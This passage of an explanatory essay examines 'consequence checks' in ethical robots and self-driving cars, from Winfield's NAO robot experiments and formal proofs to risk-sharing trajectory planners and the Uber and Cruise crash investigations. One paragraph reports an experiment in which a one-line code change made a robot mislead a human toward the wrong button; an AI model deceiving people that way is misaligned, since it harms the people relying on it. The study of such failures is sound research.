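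A penalty for switching makes the robot change course only for a clear improvement. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, added something like this to the NAO robots. Their software imposes the best action only if its score beats the next best by at least 0.2, on a scale where a person's safety runs from 0 to 1. The robot then ignores noise, but also real improvements smaller than the margin. If two rescues are equally good, the margin doesn't help a robot that hasn't started toward either person choose between them.

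Winfield says that the dilemma trials with the NAOs ran identical code, so the margin was presumably in place when the robots dithered. They may have dithered even so partly because the safety score rises steeply with distance from the danger. At its steepest point, a shift of about 8 cm in where the person is expected to stop changes the score by 0.2. A larger margin would suppress more switching, but the robots would also miss more improvements.

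Making the robot finish whatever rescue it starts would have prevented the dithering, but it would also have removed the corrections that made the second trial work. If H had stopped by itself, a fully committed robot would have gone on rescuing it while H2 fell in. A better version would commit to whom to save but keep recalculating how to get there. Even then, somebody has to decide beforehand when the robot should abandon its commitment, and that is also a moral choice. Commitment is probably more important for a car than for these robots, since a car that starts to swerve left and then changes to the right may run out of room for either.

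The engine could also forecast its own later choices by simulating sequences of actions instead of single ones. But 30 first moves, each followed by 30 possible second moves, make 900 combinations. Simulating ten seconds of each would have taken the 2014 simulator 15 seconds per round.

### Later robots and formal proofs

Vanderelst and Winfield put the check into a separate "ethical layer" on top of the robot's normal control software, so that engineers could inspect and test it on its own. The layer ran about once a second and compared at most five actions: going to either of two marked places, or intercepting the stand-in human at any of three points. In four experiments, the robot followed Asimov's three laws in their order of priority. It avoided a dangerous place by default, went there if the human ordered it to, and disobeyed an order when it had to intercept a human heading for danger.

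The layer took all of its values from its programmers. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) illustrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with a guessing game in which a robot knew which of two buttons earned a reward and a stand-in human didn't. The ethical version scored each outcome by how well the human did, and it waved its arms to point out the right button when she headed for the wrong one. They then changed one line of code, leaving the way the robot forecast outcomes the same. When the line counted only the robot's own result, the robot went for the reward itself and disregarded her. When it counted the human's result with a minus sign, the robot pointed her to the wrong button.

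That places the consequence engine on the weak reading of the check. Winfield says in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) that the robot follows harm-minimising rules that people hard-coded, and that it can't justify its decisions afterwards. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper told him that the robot could still claim to attend to one kind of moral consideration, consequences, since almost any plausible moral theory gives them some weight. In one later experiment, the robot called out "danger!" and stopped intervening if the other robot, which stood in for a human, replied that it had understood. The reply changed the robot's belief about the human but left its values unchanged.

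Another line of work tried to prove that the engine does what its designers intended. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the engine for a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program. They put a robot and two humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. They proved that the engine picks an action it predicts will end with a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. The proof covers how the engine chooses between actions, but not whether its predictions are correct.

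Dennis and colleagues could not prove that the humans never fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach. One human was always safe, but the other fell in with a probability of about 72%. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, the closest safe square to its goal, before it could detect that anyone was in danger. They stress that their grid is cruder than the real arena, so the figure is a poor guide to real robots. But the cause of the failure applies more widely, because the engine judges one action at a time and can't detect that a harmless move now will leave it with only bad options later. A car with the same limit might weigh its options carefully just before a crash without ever having considered slowing down earlier.

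Dennis and colleagues also proved that a human never falls in if the robot believes the human is in danger and has a safe path to them. This held for both humans, but it doesn't show an improvement on the physical trials, because the model never produced the dilemma that the real robot had failed to resolve. Whenever both humans were in danger at once, the hole happened to block the robot's way to the second.

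Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, connected the proof more closely to the code on a real NAO robot. Their robot replaces the single score with an ordered list of comparisons. It first compares how close to danger each option would leave the human, and moves to the next comparison only if the options tie. Options count as tied when both are good enough, such as when both leave the human at least 1.5 metres from the danger, so that small changes in the measurements don't change the decision. A planner proposes interceptions only when the ordinary options would put the human at risk, and a recorder logs the reasons for each choice.

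The model checker verified each of Asimov's laws in under a minute when there were two options to compare. With three options, Bremner and colleagues stopped it after a week. After they added assumptions about how the comparisons behave, verifying each law took between 64 and 76 hours. The original engine compared about 30 options, so this kind of exhaustive proof looks impractical for anything like a car's planner, unless engineers first narrow the choice to a few options.

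More recent work has continued the formal approach. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) again uses the human approaching a hazard as one of its verified examples. The FEAR workshop's *Welcome to FEAR 2026* announces the third international meeting on formal ethical agents and robots, in Manchester on 3 November 2026. The meeting will cover specifying, implementing and validating ethical reasoning.

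### From the arena to a road

Winfield and colleagues gave robot A the position of the hole and used overhead cameras to track the robots. The simulated world was fixed in advance, so A couldn't have responded to a new hazard. Even indoors, a robot may not know where the hazards are. *Multi-layer robotic controller for enhancing the safety of mobile robot navigation* describes a simulated smart wheelchair in a corridor with ten holes in the floor that its onboard sensors can't detect. A car has to work out from its own sensors whether there is a hazard at all, and it may be wrong.

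A also had to predict the behaviour of very few others, all of them simple machines. The engine can handle a few more robots than that. In another experiment that Winfield describes, a robot with the engine drove down a corridor among five others that moved at random. It took a slightly longer route, and none of them came within its safety radius. But those robots did little except go straight and avoid obstacles, whereas pedestrians and drivers stop, hesitate, wave each other through and look at their phones. Some researchers now use more detailed simulations of people. In *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), which is about household robots that act without being asked, a language model simulates a person's reaction when the robot has moved something. Simulating a reaction to a misplaced laptop falls far short of predicting what a child at the kerb will do.

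A was also much slower than a car. It covered at most a metre in ten seconds, so it moved no more than 5 cm between its half-second checks. A car doing 72 km/h covers 10 metres in half a second, and a ten-second forecast would have to reach 200 metres down the road. Low speed also made the rescue harmless, because A saved H by getting in its way and risked only a gentle bump. At driving speed, getting in someone's way usually causes the injury that the check is supposed to prevent.

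The last difference is that A carried no passengers. Its rule accepts any damage to the robot if this makes the human even slightly safer, which is easy to defend when the robot is a cheap machine. In a car, danger to the robot would include danger to the passengers, so a car following the rule would let them die to save a pedestrian from a bruise. If engineers counted the passengers as humans instead, the car would face the same problem as A did in the third trial, with several people in danger and no rule for choosing between them.

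## Turning predicted injuries into a score

Winfield's robot couldn't choose between two people in equal danger because nobody had given it a rule for doing so. A car's trajectory planner compares paths that endanger different people to different degrees, so its designers have to reduce all of that to one number per path. Goodall wrote down the simplest way to do this in 2014. For a path $X$ with possible outcomes $x$, the score is

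$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

where $s(x)$ is the severity of an outcome and $P(x \mid X)$ is its probability if the car takes that path. The sum is the path's expected severity, and the car takes the path with the lowest one.

Suppose that on Goodall's bridge, hitting the bus head-on has a severity of 0.5 and clipping it off-centre 0.8. Squeezing past on the right is then better than the head-on crash only if the probability that the bus swings back is above 37.5%. Goodall describes that as unlikely, so the car brakes and hits the bus. Driving off the bridge is harder to score, because someone must first decide how a severe crash that injures only the car's passengers compares with a moderate one that also injures people on the bus. Goodall calls the probabilities the most technically complex part of the formula and the severities the most morally difficult.

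### The helmet objection

The obvious ways to measure severity give results that many people would reject. If engineers measure it in dollars, using insurance data, a car that must hit one of two vehicles will hit the cheaper one. If they measure it in injuries, the car will hit the vehicle with the better safety rating, for the same reason it would steer into the motorcyclist with the helmet. Goodall's objection applies to both cases.

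In a single crash, hitting the rider with the helmet does make a death less likely, because that rider is better protected. But once riders know how the cars behave, wearing a helmet becomes slightly less attractive, and total deaths could rise. Even if they didn't, the rider with the helmet would still have a complaint about being hit because they took a precaution.

Engineers can leave helmets out of the calculation, but they know this makes the forecast less accurate. They then have to decide whether to leave out many other facts too. Goodall cites statistics on the drivers in two-car crashes: a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one, and a driver travelling alone is 14% more likely to die than one with a passenger, who adds weight to the car. A car could use any of these facts to predict injuries better. Most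 people would let it use the speed of the other vehicle and forbid it to use the driver's sex, but engineers can't work out from crash data which facts the car should be allowed to use.

### From candidate paths to a risk for each person

Much of the current work on this problem builds on or criticizes a planner from the Technical University of Munich. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) laid the groundwork for it by arguing that neither fixed rules nor plain utilitarianism is adequate. Rules ignore how probable an outcome is. A utilitarian cost function can handle any situation, but it may sacrifice one person whenever that produces a better total. The paper recommended an "ethics of risk", in which the planner continuously distributes risk among road users, even when a crash is still unlikely.

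Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) turned the idea into open-source software, described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the following year. The planner generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. It discards paths that are too dangerous if safer ones are available, then picks the path with the lowest penalty score. It repeats this process at every time step.

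The risk estimate begins with a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. For each future moment, the network gives each road user's most likely position and a bell-shaped spread around it. The planner uses this spread and the sizes of the car and the other road user to calculate the probability that they collide at that moment. The calculation leaves out other sources of uncertainty, such as sensor or steering errors.

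Even the movement predictions are unreliable. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) used the same prediction network and noticed that it often predicted physically impossible movements and understated the uncertainty in the first few moments. They had to switch to a simpler model whenever a prediction exceeded a limit on acceleration.

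To estimate harm, the planner first works out how abruptly a collision would change each road user's velocity. For road user A, hit by road user B, this is

$$D = u\,\frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}, \qquad u^2 = (v_A - v_B\cos\alpha)^2 + (v_B\sin\alpha)^2$$

where $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed, and $\alpha$ is the angle between their directions of travel. The speed at which they close on each other is $u$, and the fraction is A's share of the shock. Suppose a 1,500 kg car and a 12,000 kg bus collide head-on, each travelling at 10 m/s. They close at 20 m/s. The car's velocity changes by 17.8 m/s and the bus's by only 2.2 m/s, so the people in the car are in far more danger.

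A second formula converts this change into harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(k_0 - k_1D - k_2)}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to crash reports collected by the US road safety agency, NHTSA, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. The term $k_2$ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The result is based on the probability that somebody suffers a serious injury or worse. It is close to 0 for a gentle bump, rises steeply at moderate speeds, and flattens out just below 1.

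The formula leaves out property damage, age and gender. It also doesn't rank death against lifelong disability, since Geisslinger and colleagues didn't want to decide in general which is worse. But leaving out the ranking is also a decision, because a collision that would almost certainly cause serious but survivable injuries can score about the same as one that would almost certainly kill.

The formula doesn't include helmets either, so Goodall's example doesn't apply to it. His objection about safer vehicles still partly applies, because the formula includes mass, and mass protects people much as a good safety rating does. If the car must hit either a small hatchback or a heavy SUV at the same speed, the formula predicts less harm to the people in the SUV. That gives the planner some reason to hit the SUV, although the car's own passengers would then take more of the shock.

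The planner calculates a person's risk at each moment by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause. These risks are not independent, since a car that is about to hit a cyclist now will probably still be about to hit him a tenth of a second later. The planner therefore uses the highest value along the path as the person's overall risk instead of adding the values up.

### The maximum acceptable risk

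Before the planner compares scores, it sorts the paths into four levels of validity and chooses only from the highest level that contains a path. To be fully valid, a path must stay below a threshold that Geisslinger and colleagues call the maximum acceptable risk. For example, if overtaking a cyclist would exceed the threshold but staying behind is fully valid, the planner rejects overtaking, no matter how much time it would save.

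The threshold works much like a fixed rule, except that it applies to a forecast rather than a type of situation. Ordinary costs let the planner accept more danger to save time, and the threshold limits how much. Below the threshold, the planner still makes this trade by adding the cost of risk to the costs of slow progress and uncomfortable driving. If no valid path is left, it ignores comfort and progress and counts only risk.

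The car itself might collide with several road users, so the planner combines its separate risks as if they were independent. For example, risks of 0.02 and 0.03 combine to 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.049.

The threshold can't be zero, or the car would never move, a problem roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value, but they note that authorities already set such limits implicitly, for example through speed limits. They take the current safety of human drivers as a first indication of what people tolerate, and expect the public to demand considerably more safety from machines.

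### Four ways to share risk

The planner's risk cost combines four principles, each with its own formula. Let $R_i$ be the risk to road user $i$, $H_i$ the harm that road user could suffer, and $n$ the number of road users. The formulas for the first three are

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} R_i, \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i - R_j|, \qquad J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}$$

The Bayes term, $J_B$, is the average risk, which is close to Goodall's sum. Minimising it is the utilitarian part of the planner. The equality term, $J_E$, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. On its own it would be a poor guide, since a path that put everyone in the same grave danger would score zero, the best possible score.

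The maximin term, $J_M$, is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable. It is based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members. Because the term ignores probability, it tends to be much larger than the other two, and engineers can shrink it by setting the exponent $\gamma$ above 1.

Suppose the exponent is 1 and the car has two options. Option A puts three people at a risk of 0.02 each, and the greatest possible harm to anyone is 0.9. Option B puts two people at no risk and the third at 0.045, and the greatest possible harm is 0.5.

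| Cost | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Equality | 0 | 0.030 |
| Maximin | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.920 | 0.545 |
| Total without maximin | 0.020 | 0.045 |

With equal weights, B wins easily. Without the maximin term, A wins, although the forecast is exactly the same.

Giving the three terms equal weights lets the maximin term decide almost everything, because the other two are only a few hundredths. With all three terms included, A wins only if engineers cut the maximin weight to less than a sixteenth of the others or raise the exponent above about 35. If they drop maximin altogether, A wins unless they make the Bayes weight more than six times the equality weight. Engineers can't use crash data to determine which of these settings is right, because choosing the weights is a moral decision. Someone who cares most about the total will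 want B, while someone who thinks it unfair to put all the risk on one person will want A.

Dividing by the number of road users also means that endangering the same person adds less to the Bayes cost on a crowded street than on an empty one. Suppose the car detects 27 more people, none of whom is at risk under either option. The Bayes cost of B falls from 0.015 to 0.0015. B still beats A on this term, but the term now counts for a tenth as much against a delay. The maximum acceptable risk and the maximin term don't shrink in this way, which is a good reason for keeping them.

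Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner soon after its publication. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo objected that it takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The example shows the second problem, since equality and maximin recommend different options. That alone doesn't seem fatal, because people also have to weigh conflicting principles. The planner's lack of an argument for any particular weighting is more worrying.

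### Discounting people who cause the danger

The fourth principle is responsibility. The planner gives each road user a value $r_i$, from 0 for no responsibility to just under 1, and subtracts that share of the person's risk from the Bayes term. If a pedestrian's responsibility is 0.5, the Bayes term includes only half of the risk to him. Geisslinger and colleagues don't allow a value of 1, because the term would then exclude the risk to him entirely.

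Responsibility can arise in three ways:

- **Breaking traffic rules.** The planner works out the area that each road user could reach physically and legally in the time available. If a possible collision lies outside that area, it may hold the road user responsible.
- **Driving something heavy.** Every motorised road user gets a small amount of responsibility that depends on mass, since cars and trucks bring most of the danger into traffic.
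- **Having had other options.** In a rear-end collision, the driver behind could have kept more distance and is usually responsible.

This fits the German Ethics Commission's rule protecting people who had no part in creating a risk, and Geisslinger and colleagues hope it will also discourage pedestrians from counting on automated cars to stop and stepping in front of them.

The amount of responsibility to assign for each kind of violation is still undecided, but the principle has a more serious problem. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly differs from one running for his life, and that a car can't be expected to know which is which. A child chasing a ball raises the same problem. None of the three sources of responsibility depends on age, so the planner would discount the child's risk as it would an adult's. Engineers could make an exception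 for children, but the car would then have to estimate ages, which the harm formula was designed to avoid.

Accounting for responsibility may also change the choice less than one would expect. Suppose the third person in option B caused the danger, and the planner compares the options without maximin. Even if it discounts nearly all of that person's risk in the Bayes term, B still scores above 0.03 because the equality term has no such discount. The planner therefore chooses A, which has a lower score of 0.02, and the others share the risk equally with the person who caused the danger.

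### Testing the planner in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner, with equal weights for all principles, in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were dangerous situations made by hand. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that didn't consider risk.

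Because nearly all risks were close to zero, the comparison used the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners, which both considered risk, reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The car's own risk was similar under these two planners, but the ethical one put other road users at much less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. It shifted some of their risk to the car, but their risk fell by more than the car's rose. They still had the highest risk, since any collision hurts them more.

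The simulated crashes supported this only in part. When Geisslinger and colleagues added up the harm in the accidents that actually happened, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. They attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents, and both explanations are plausible. But the accident results are better evidence than the risk figures, which come from the same kind of estimate that the planner was built to minimise.

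Reporting the groups separately was right. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that a system designed to minimise crashes could simply move the danger from people in cars to people outside them, while the total goes down. He argues that cars should follow the simplest fixed rule, which is to brake by default and not take evasive action.

The tests were also limited because the simulated road users followed scripts and didn't respond to the car, so nobody slowed down to let it in or swerved to avoid it. For this reason, Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility principle out of the evaluation. According to a university press release on Presseportal, the next step was to try the software on a research vehicle called EDGAR.

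### Training a car on the same costs

The Munich planner calculates its costs while the car is driving. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, moved most of this work into training. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in a simulator and gradually learns which ones earn the most reward. Their agent earned reward for making progress at a suitable speed and 25 points for reaching its destination. It lost 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. (It also lost 15 for leaving the road, so these points treat hitting a pedestrian as no worse than driving off the road.)

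Li and Okhrin added an ethical cost that uses the Munich harm formula and the Bayes, equality and maximin terms. The agent had to maximize its reward while keeping its expected total cost under a limit. A selfish version counted only the risk to the car, and a standard version had no such cost.

The agents were trained on 1,300 traffic scenarios from a Waymo dataset recorded in six American cities, then tested on 75 new scenarios. The average risks under the strictest cost limit, 0.6, were as follows.

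| Agent | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all. Even the selfish agent made other people much safer, because avoiding a collision also protects whoever the car would have hit. The further gain from the ethical cost is small compared with the standard deviation of the results, which was about 0.07 for both agents. Li and Okhrin also conclude that ethical driving is safer for the car itself. That held for two of their three cost limits, but with the loosest limit the selfish agent did slightly better, at 0.025 against 0.031.

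The ethical cost led to ethical driving only when the agent had enough practice on dangerous moments. These are rare in ordinary traffic, so Li and Okhrin made the agent revisit the most informative ones more often during training. Without this step, the ethical agent put others at slightly more risk than the selfish one did (0.165 against 0.154), even though the values its designers had given it were the same.

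In one test, the car was behind a cyclist on a narrow two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard agent tried to overtake and left the cyclist very little room, while the full ethical agent stayed behind the cyclist.

The agent decided to stay behind without checking the consequences on the road. During training, the software forecast where nearby vehicles would go and penalized the agent for the risks. The finished agent doesn't receive those forecasts. It acts on the positions and speeds around it, using what it learned in training, so the moral comparison happens almost entirely at design time. Some of the forecasting may survive implicitly in the network, as Li and Okhrin believe, but nobody can inspect it as they could inspect the Munich planner's list of risks.

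The pedestrians and cyclists were also unrealistically easy to predict. Li and Okhrin estimated the risk to them from their recorded paths, with some random noise added, but a car on the road can't know in advance which paths people will take.

### Risk from the other driver's point of view

When a self-driving car overtakes a slower vehicle through the driver's blind spot and then cuts in, its calculations may rate the manoeuvre as safe. But the other driver is in more danger than the calculations suggest, because that driver didn't expect the manoeuvre. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore gave their planner two estimates for each possible collision. One uses the car's uncertainty about the other road user, and the other uses that road user's presumed uncertainty about the car.

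They criticise the Munich planner for ignoring such differences, including how badly a collision would injure each side. The criticism about injuries seems unfair, since the Munich harm formula gives the car and the bus very different values. They are right about uncertainty, because the Munich planner uses only the car's own predictions.

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested three versions of their planner. The egoistic version minimised risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic version minimised it from everyone else's, and the collective version minimised the average of the two. They simulated 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merges, and 65 recorded on a highway in California.

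Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. These figures vary with how uncertain the others were assumed to be about the car. The altruistic version did worst overall because it put the car at considerable risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective version did. This counts against the idea that an ethical car should simply put itself last.

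The assumed uncertainty also changed how the car drove. In one merging scenario, the collective version accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap further back. Tolksdorf and colleagues call this a form of "self-reflection". That term is too strong, because the car estimates how predictable it is but never questions its values, so this remains a check on the weak reading.

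As in Munich, the other road users didn't react to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues also had to set those road users' uncertainty by hand as low, moderate or high, because models of what a driver expects from the car next to him barely exist yet. The percentages show what a car could gain if it could find out what other people expect.

### Scoring reasons as well as injuries

People on the road care about more than injury. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) starts from a real case in which a Tesla stayed behind a slow cyclist because double solid lines prohibited overtaking, while a human driver ahead overtook anyway. The paper simulates a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a seven-metre-wide road with no oncoming traffic, and scores four paths for the car: passing with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind.

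Each path got a score between 0 and 1 from three points of view. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, and the driver wants to avoid delay. The cyclist wants enough room and doesn't want a car behind him for long. When the three points of view were weighted equally, overtaking with the *smallest* gap ranked first and staying behind the cyclist ranked last.

That is an uncomfortable result for a method meant to protect the cyclist. It probably arises partly because Suryana and colleagues average each score over the whole path, so a close pass that lasts a second or two hardly affects the cyclist's total. The Munich planner uses the most dangerous moment instead, which is surely better when the danger is a collision. Suryana and colleagues don't endorse breaking the law, and they present their method as a way to evaluate paths produced by another planner.

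Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which path won. A heavier weight for the cyclist led to the large gap, and a heavier weight for the policymaker kept the car behind. Suryana and colleagues tried to prevent lopsided settings by multiplying the total by a balance factor, which is highest when all three parties have equal weight and zero if any of them has no weight. But for a given set of weights, the factor is the same for every path, so it can lower all four scores together but can't change which path wins, except by making them all tie at zero.

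There are some arguments for unequal weights. Several of the experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) stressed the protection of vulnerable people, which would favour giving the cyclist more than a third. It is less clear who should choose the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues want society to agree on them, with room for differences between countries and even individuals. Their 2021 paper describes two opposing proposals. One gives passengers an "ethical knob" that runs from altruist to egoist, with a higher insurance premium toward the egoist end. The other is a single mandatory setting, supported by a game-theoretic argument that it would be better for everyone. Researchers have also begun to model public preferences directly, as in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical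 goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025).

The cyclist has no control over the knob. Passengers could reasonably choose how much risk to accept for themselves, but a setting that shifts risk onto other people also needs those people's agreement, which passengers don't get by paying a higher insurance premium.

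## What the forecast leaves out: evidence from real crashes

Every score in a reflective consequence check depends on a forecast. Designers can give a cyclist's safety any weight they choose, but the weight makes no difference if the software hasn't detected the cyclist or predicts that he will turn off before the car arrives. Forecasts can fail in four ways, and Goodall's bus on the bridge can illustrate all of them.

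The software can misread the scene, for instance by placing the bus half a metre too far left. It can read the scene correctly but mispredict what someone will do, such as predicting that the bus will swing back when its driver has fainted. The model can also lack the type of situation that occurs. If it treats every vehicle as moving independently, it can't forecast that a truck will run into the bus and push it forward. Or the forecast can be correct but stop too soon, so that the car squeezes past the bus as planned but is sideways in front of a motorcyclist two seconds after the forecast ends.

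A better harm score would fix none of these.

### Acting on a belief about the road

In the trolley problem, the bystander knows exactly where each track leads. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that a self-driving car makes a different kind of decision. Roff starts from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step, in which each action moves the world from one state to another and earns a reward. Chess fits this model well because both players can see the whole board. A car has only a partial view of the road, since its sensors have a limited range and a parked van hides whatever is behind it, and the scene changes while the computer processes the data.

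Roff therefore expects cars to use a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. The software never has the true state of the world. It has a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in, and it updates that belief as readings come in. If the belief is $b$, and the car takes action $a$ and then gets reading $o$, the standard update is

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a)\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)$$

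The sum predicts where things will have moved, and the factor in front of it corrects the prediction using the new reading.

Suppose the software gives a 30% probability that a shape ahead is a person crossing the road and 70% that it is a stationary object. The next reading places the shape half a metre closer to the car's lane. Such a reading has a probability of 0.8 if the shape is a person crossing and, because sensors make errors, 0.1 if it is stationary. The probability of a person crossing rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. A second reading like it raises the figure to 96%.

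A car of this kind makes a long series of small decisions that it can revise, and each option has a range of possible outcomes. It would rarely have to choose between two known outcomes. Roff adds that the mathematics can't determine which outcome is right, because engineers have to specify that before the car can learn anything.

Roff seems right about how cars decide, but uncertainty doesn't remove the moral choice, because the planner still has to distribute risk among people. Some of today's trained networks may not calculate an explicit belief, though they have the same partial view of the road. The most useful point for a consequence check is that a belief has to draw on earlier readings. In the example, a single reading is weak evidence, and the software reaches high confidence only because it keeps the earlier ones.

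### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the software never recognised

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

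| Seconds before impact | Label | Expected path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
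| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for that kind of object. It usually assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of continuing along their lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions and treated the object as if it had just appeared.

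The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still have projected Herzberg's path from her speed, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, and it never labelled her one at all. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for jaywalking.

The software misread the scene and mispredicted her path, and both errors go back to a type of situation that its designers had left out. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and at 72 km/h it could have stopped in about 29 metres without exceeding the braking limit Uber had set. If the software had kept her past positions, it could have predicted with fair confidence that she was heading for the car's lane, even if it couldn't reliably classify what she was.

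A consequence check would not have helped during those seconds. It would have used the same predictions, which showed nobody in the car's way, and scored the harm of driving on as zero.

That changed 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software correctly predicted a collision. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. In such cases, the software held off braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the software was designed to brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this would prevent the collision altogether. It wouldn't, so the software sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

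Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. It was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 70 km/h 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had started braking that hard after a delay of 0.2 seconds, it would have hit her at roughly 23 km/h. A consequence check might well have helped at that point, because the forecast was now right and any score that counts severity would rank the slower collision as much better. But a fixed rule to brake as hard as possible whenever a collision is imminent would have done the same. After the crash, Uber changed its software to brake to reduce the severity of a collision as well as to prevent one, and to keep an object's past positions when its label changed. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told the NTSB the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

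The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking down toward her phone for five of the last six seconds, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking system, so the car had no backup software.

### San Francisco, 2023: a collision between two other people

Unlike Uber's prototype, which had a human backup, the Cruise robotaxi that hit a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 had nobody in it. Cruise (2024), a subsidiary of General Motors, released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) reconstructs the timeline from both parts and recommends assuming that they show Cruise in the best possible light.

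The robotaxi and a Nissan pulled away side by side from a green light while a woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against her signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane first. The software predicted that she would leave the lane in time, so the car sped up from 9 to 22 km/h while she was still in front of it. She did leave in time, but then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

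At that point, 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But Exponent found that the software compared those paths only with the robotaxi's own, so it did not check whether the Nissan and the woman might collide. In a shorter account, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman infers that the software had no way to represent such a collision or its results.

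The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi's software lost track of her, detected something in the space ahead, and began braking a quarter of a second before the car hit her at 30 km/h. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented the contact. It also concluded that the crash might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the calculation, because the Nissan hit her about two seconds before the brake command would have been needed.

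The car's model was missing a type of situation, collisions between other people. The measurements and individual predictions were good, but a consequence check that used the same model would not have flagged driving on as a problem. A model that included such collisions would have given the car almost five seconds' warning. A fixed rule might also have worked. As Koopman points out, California law already requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time.

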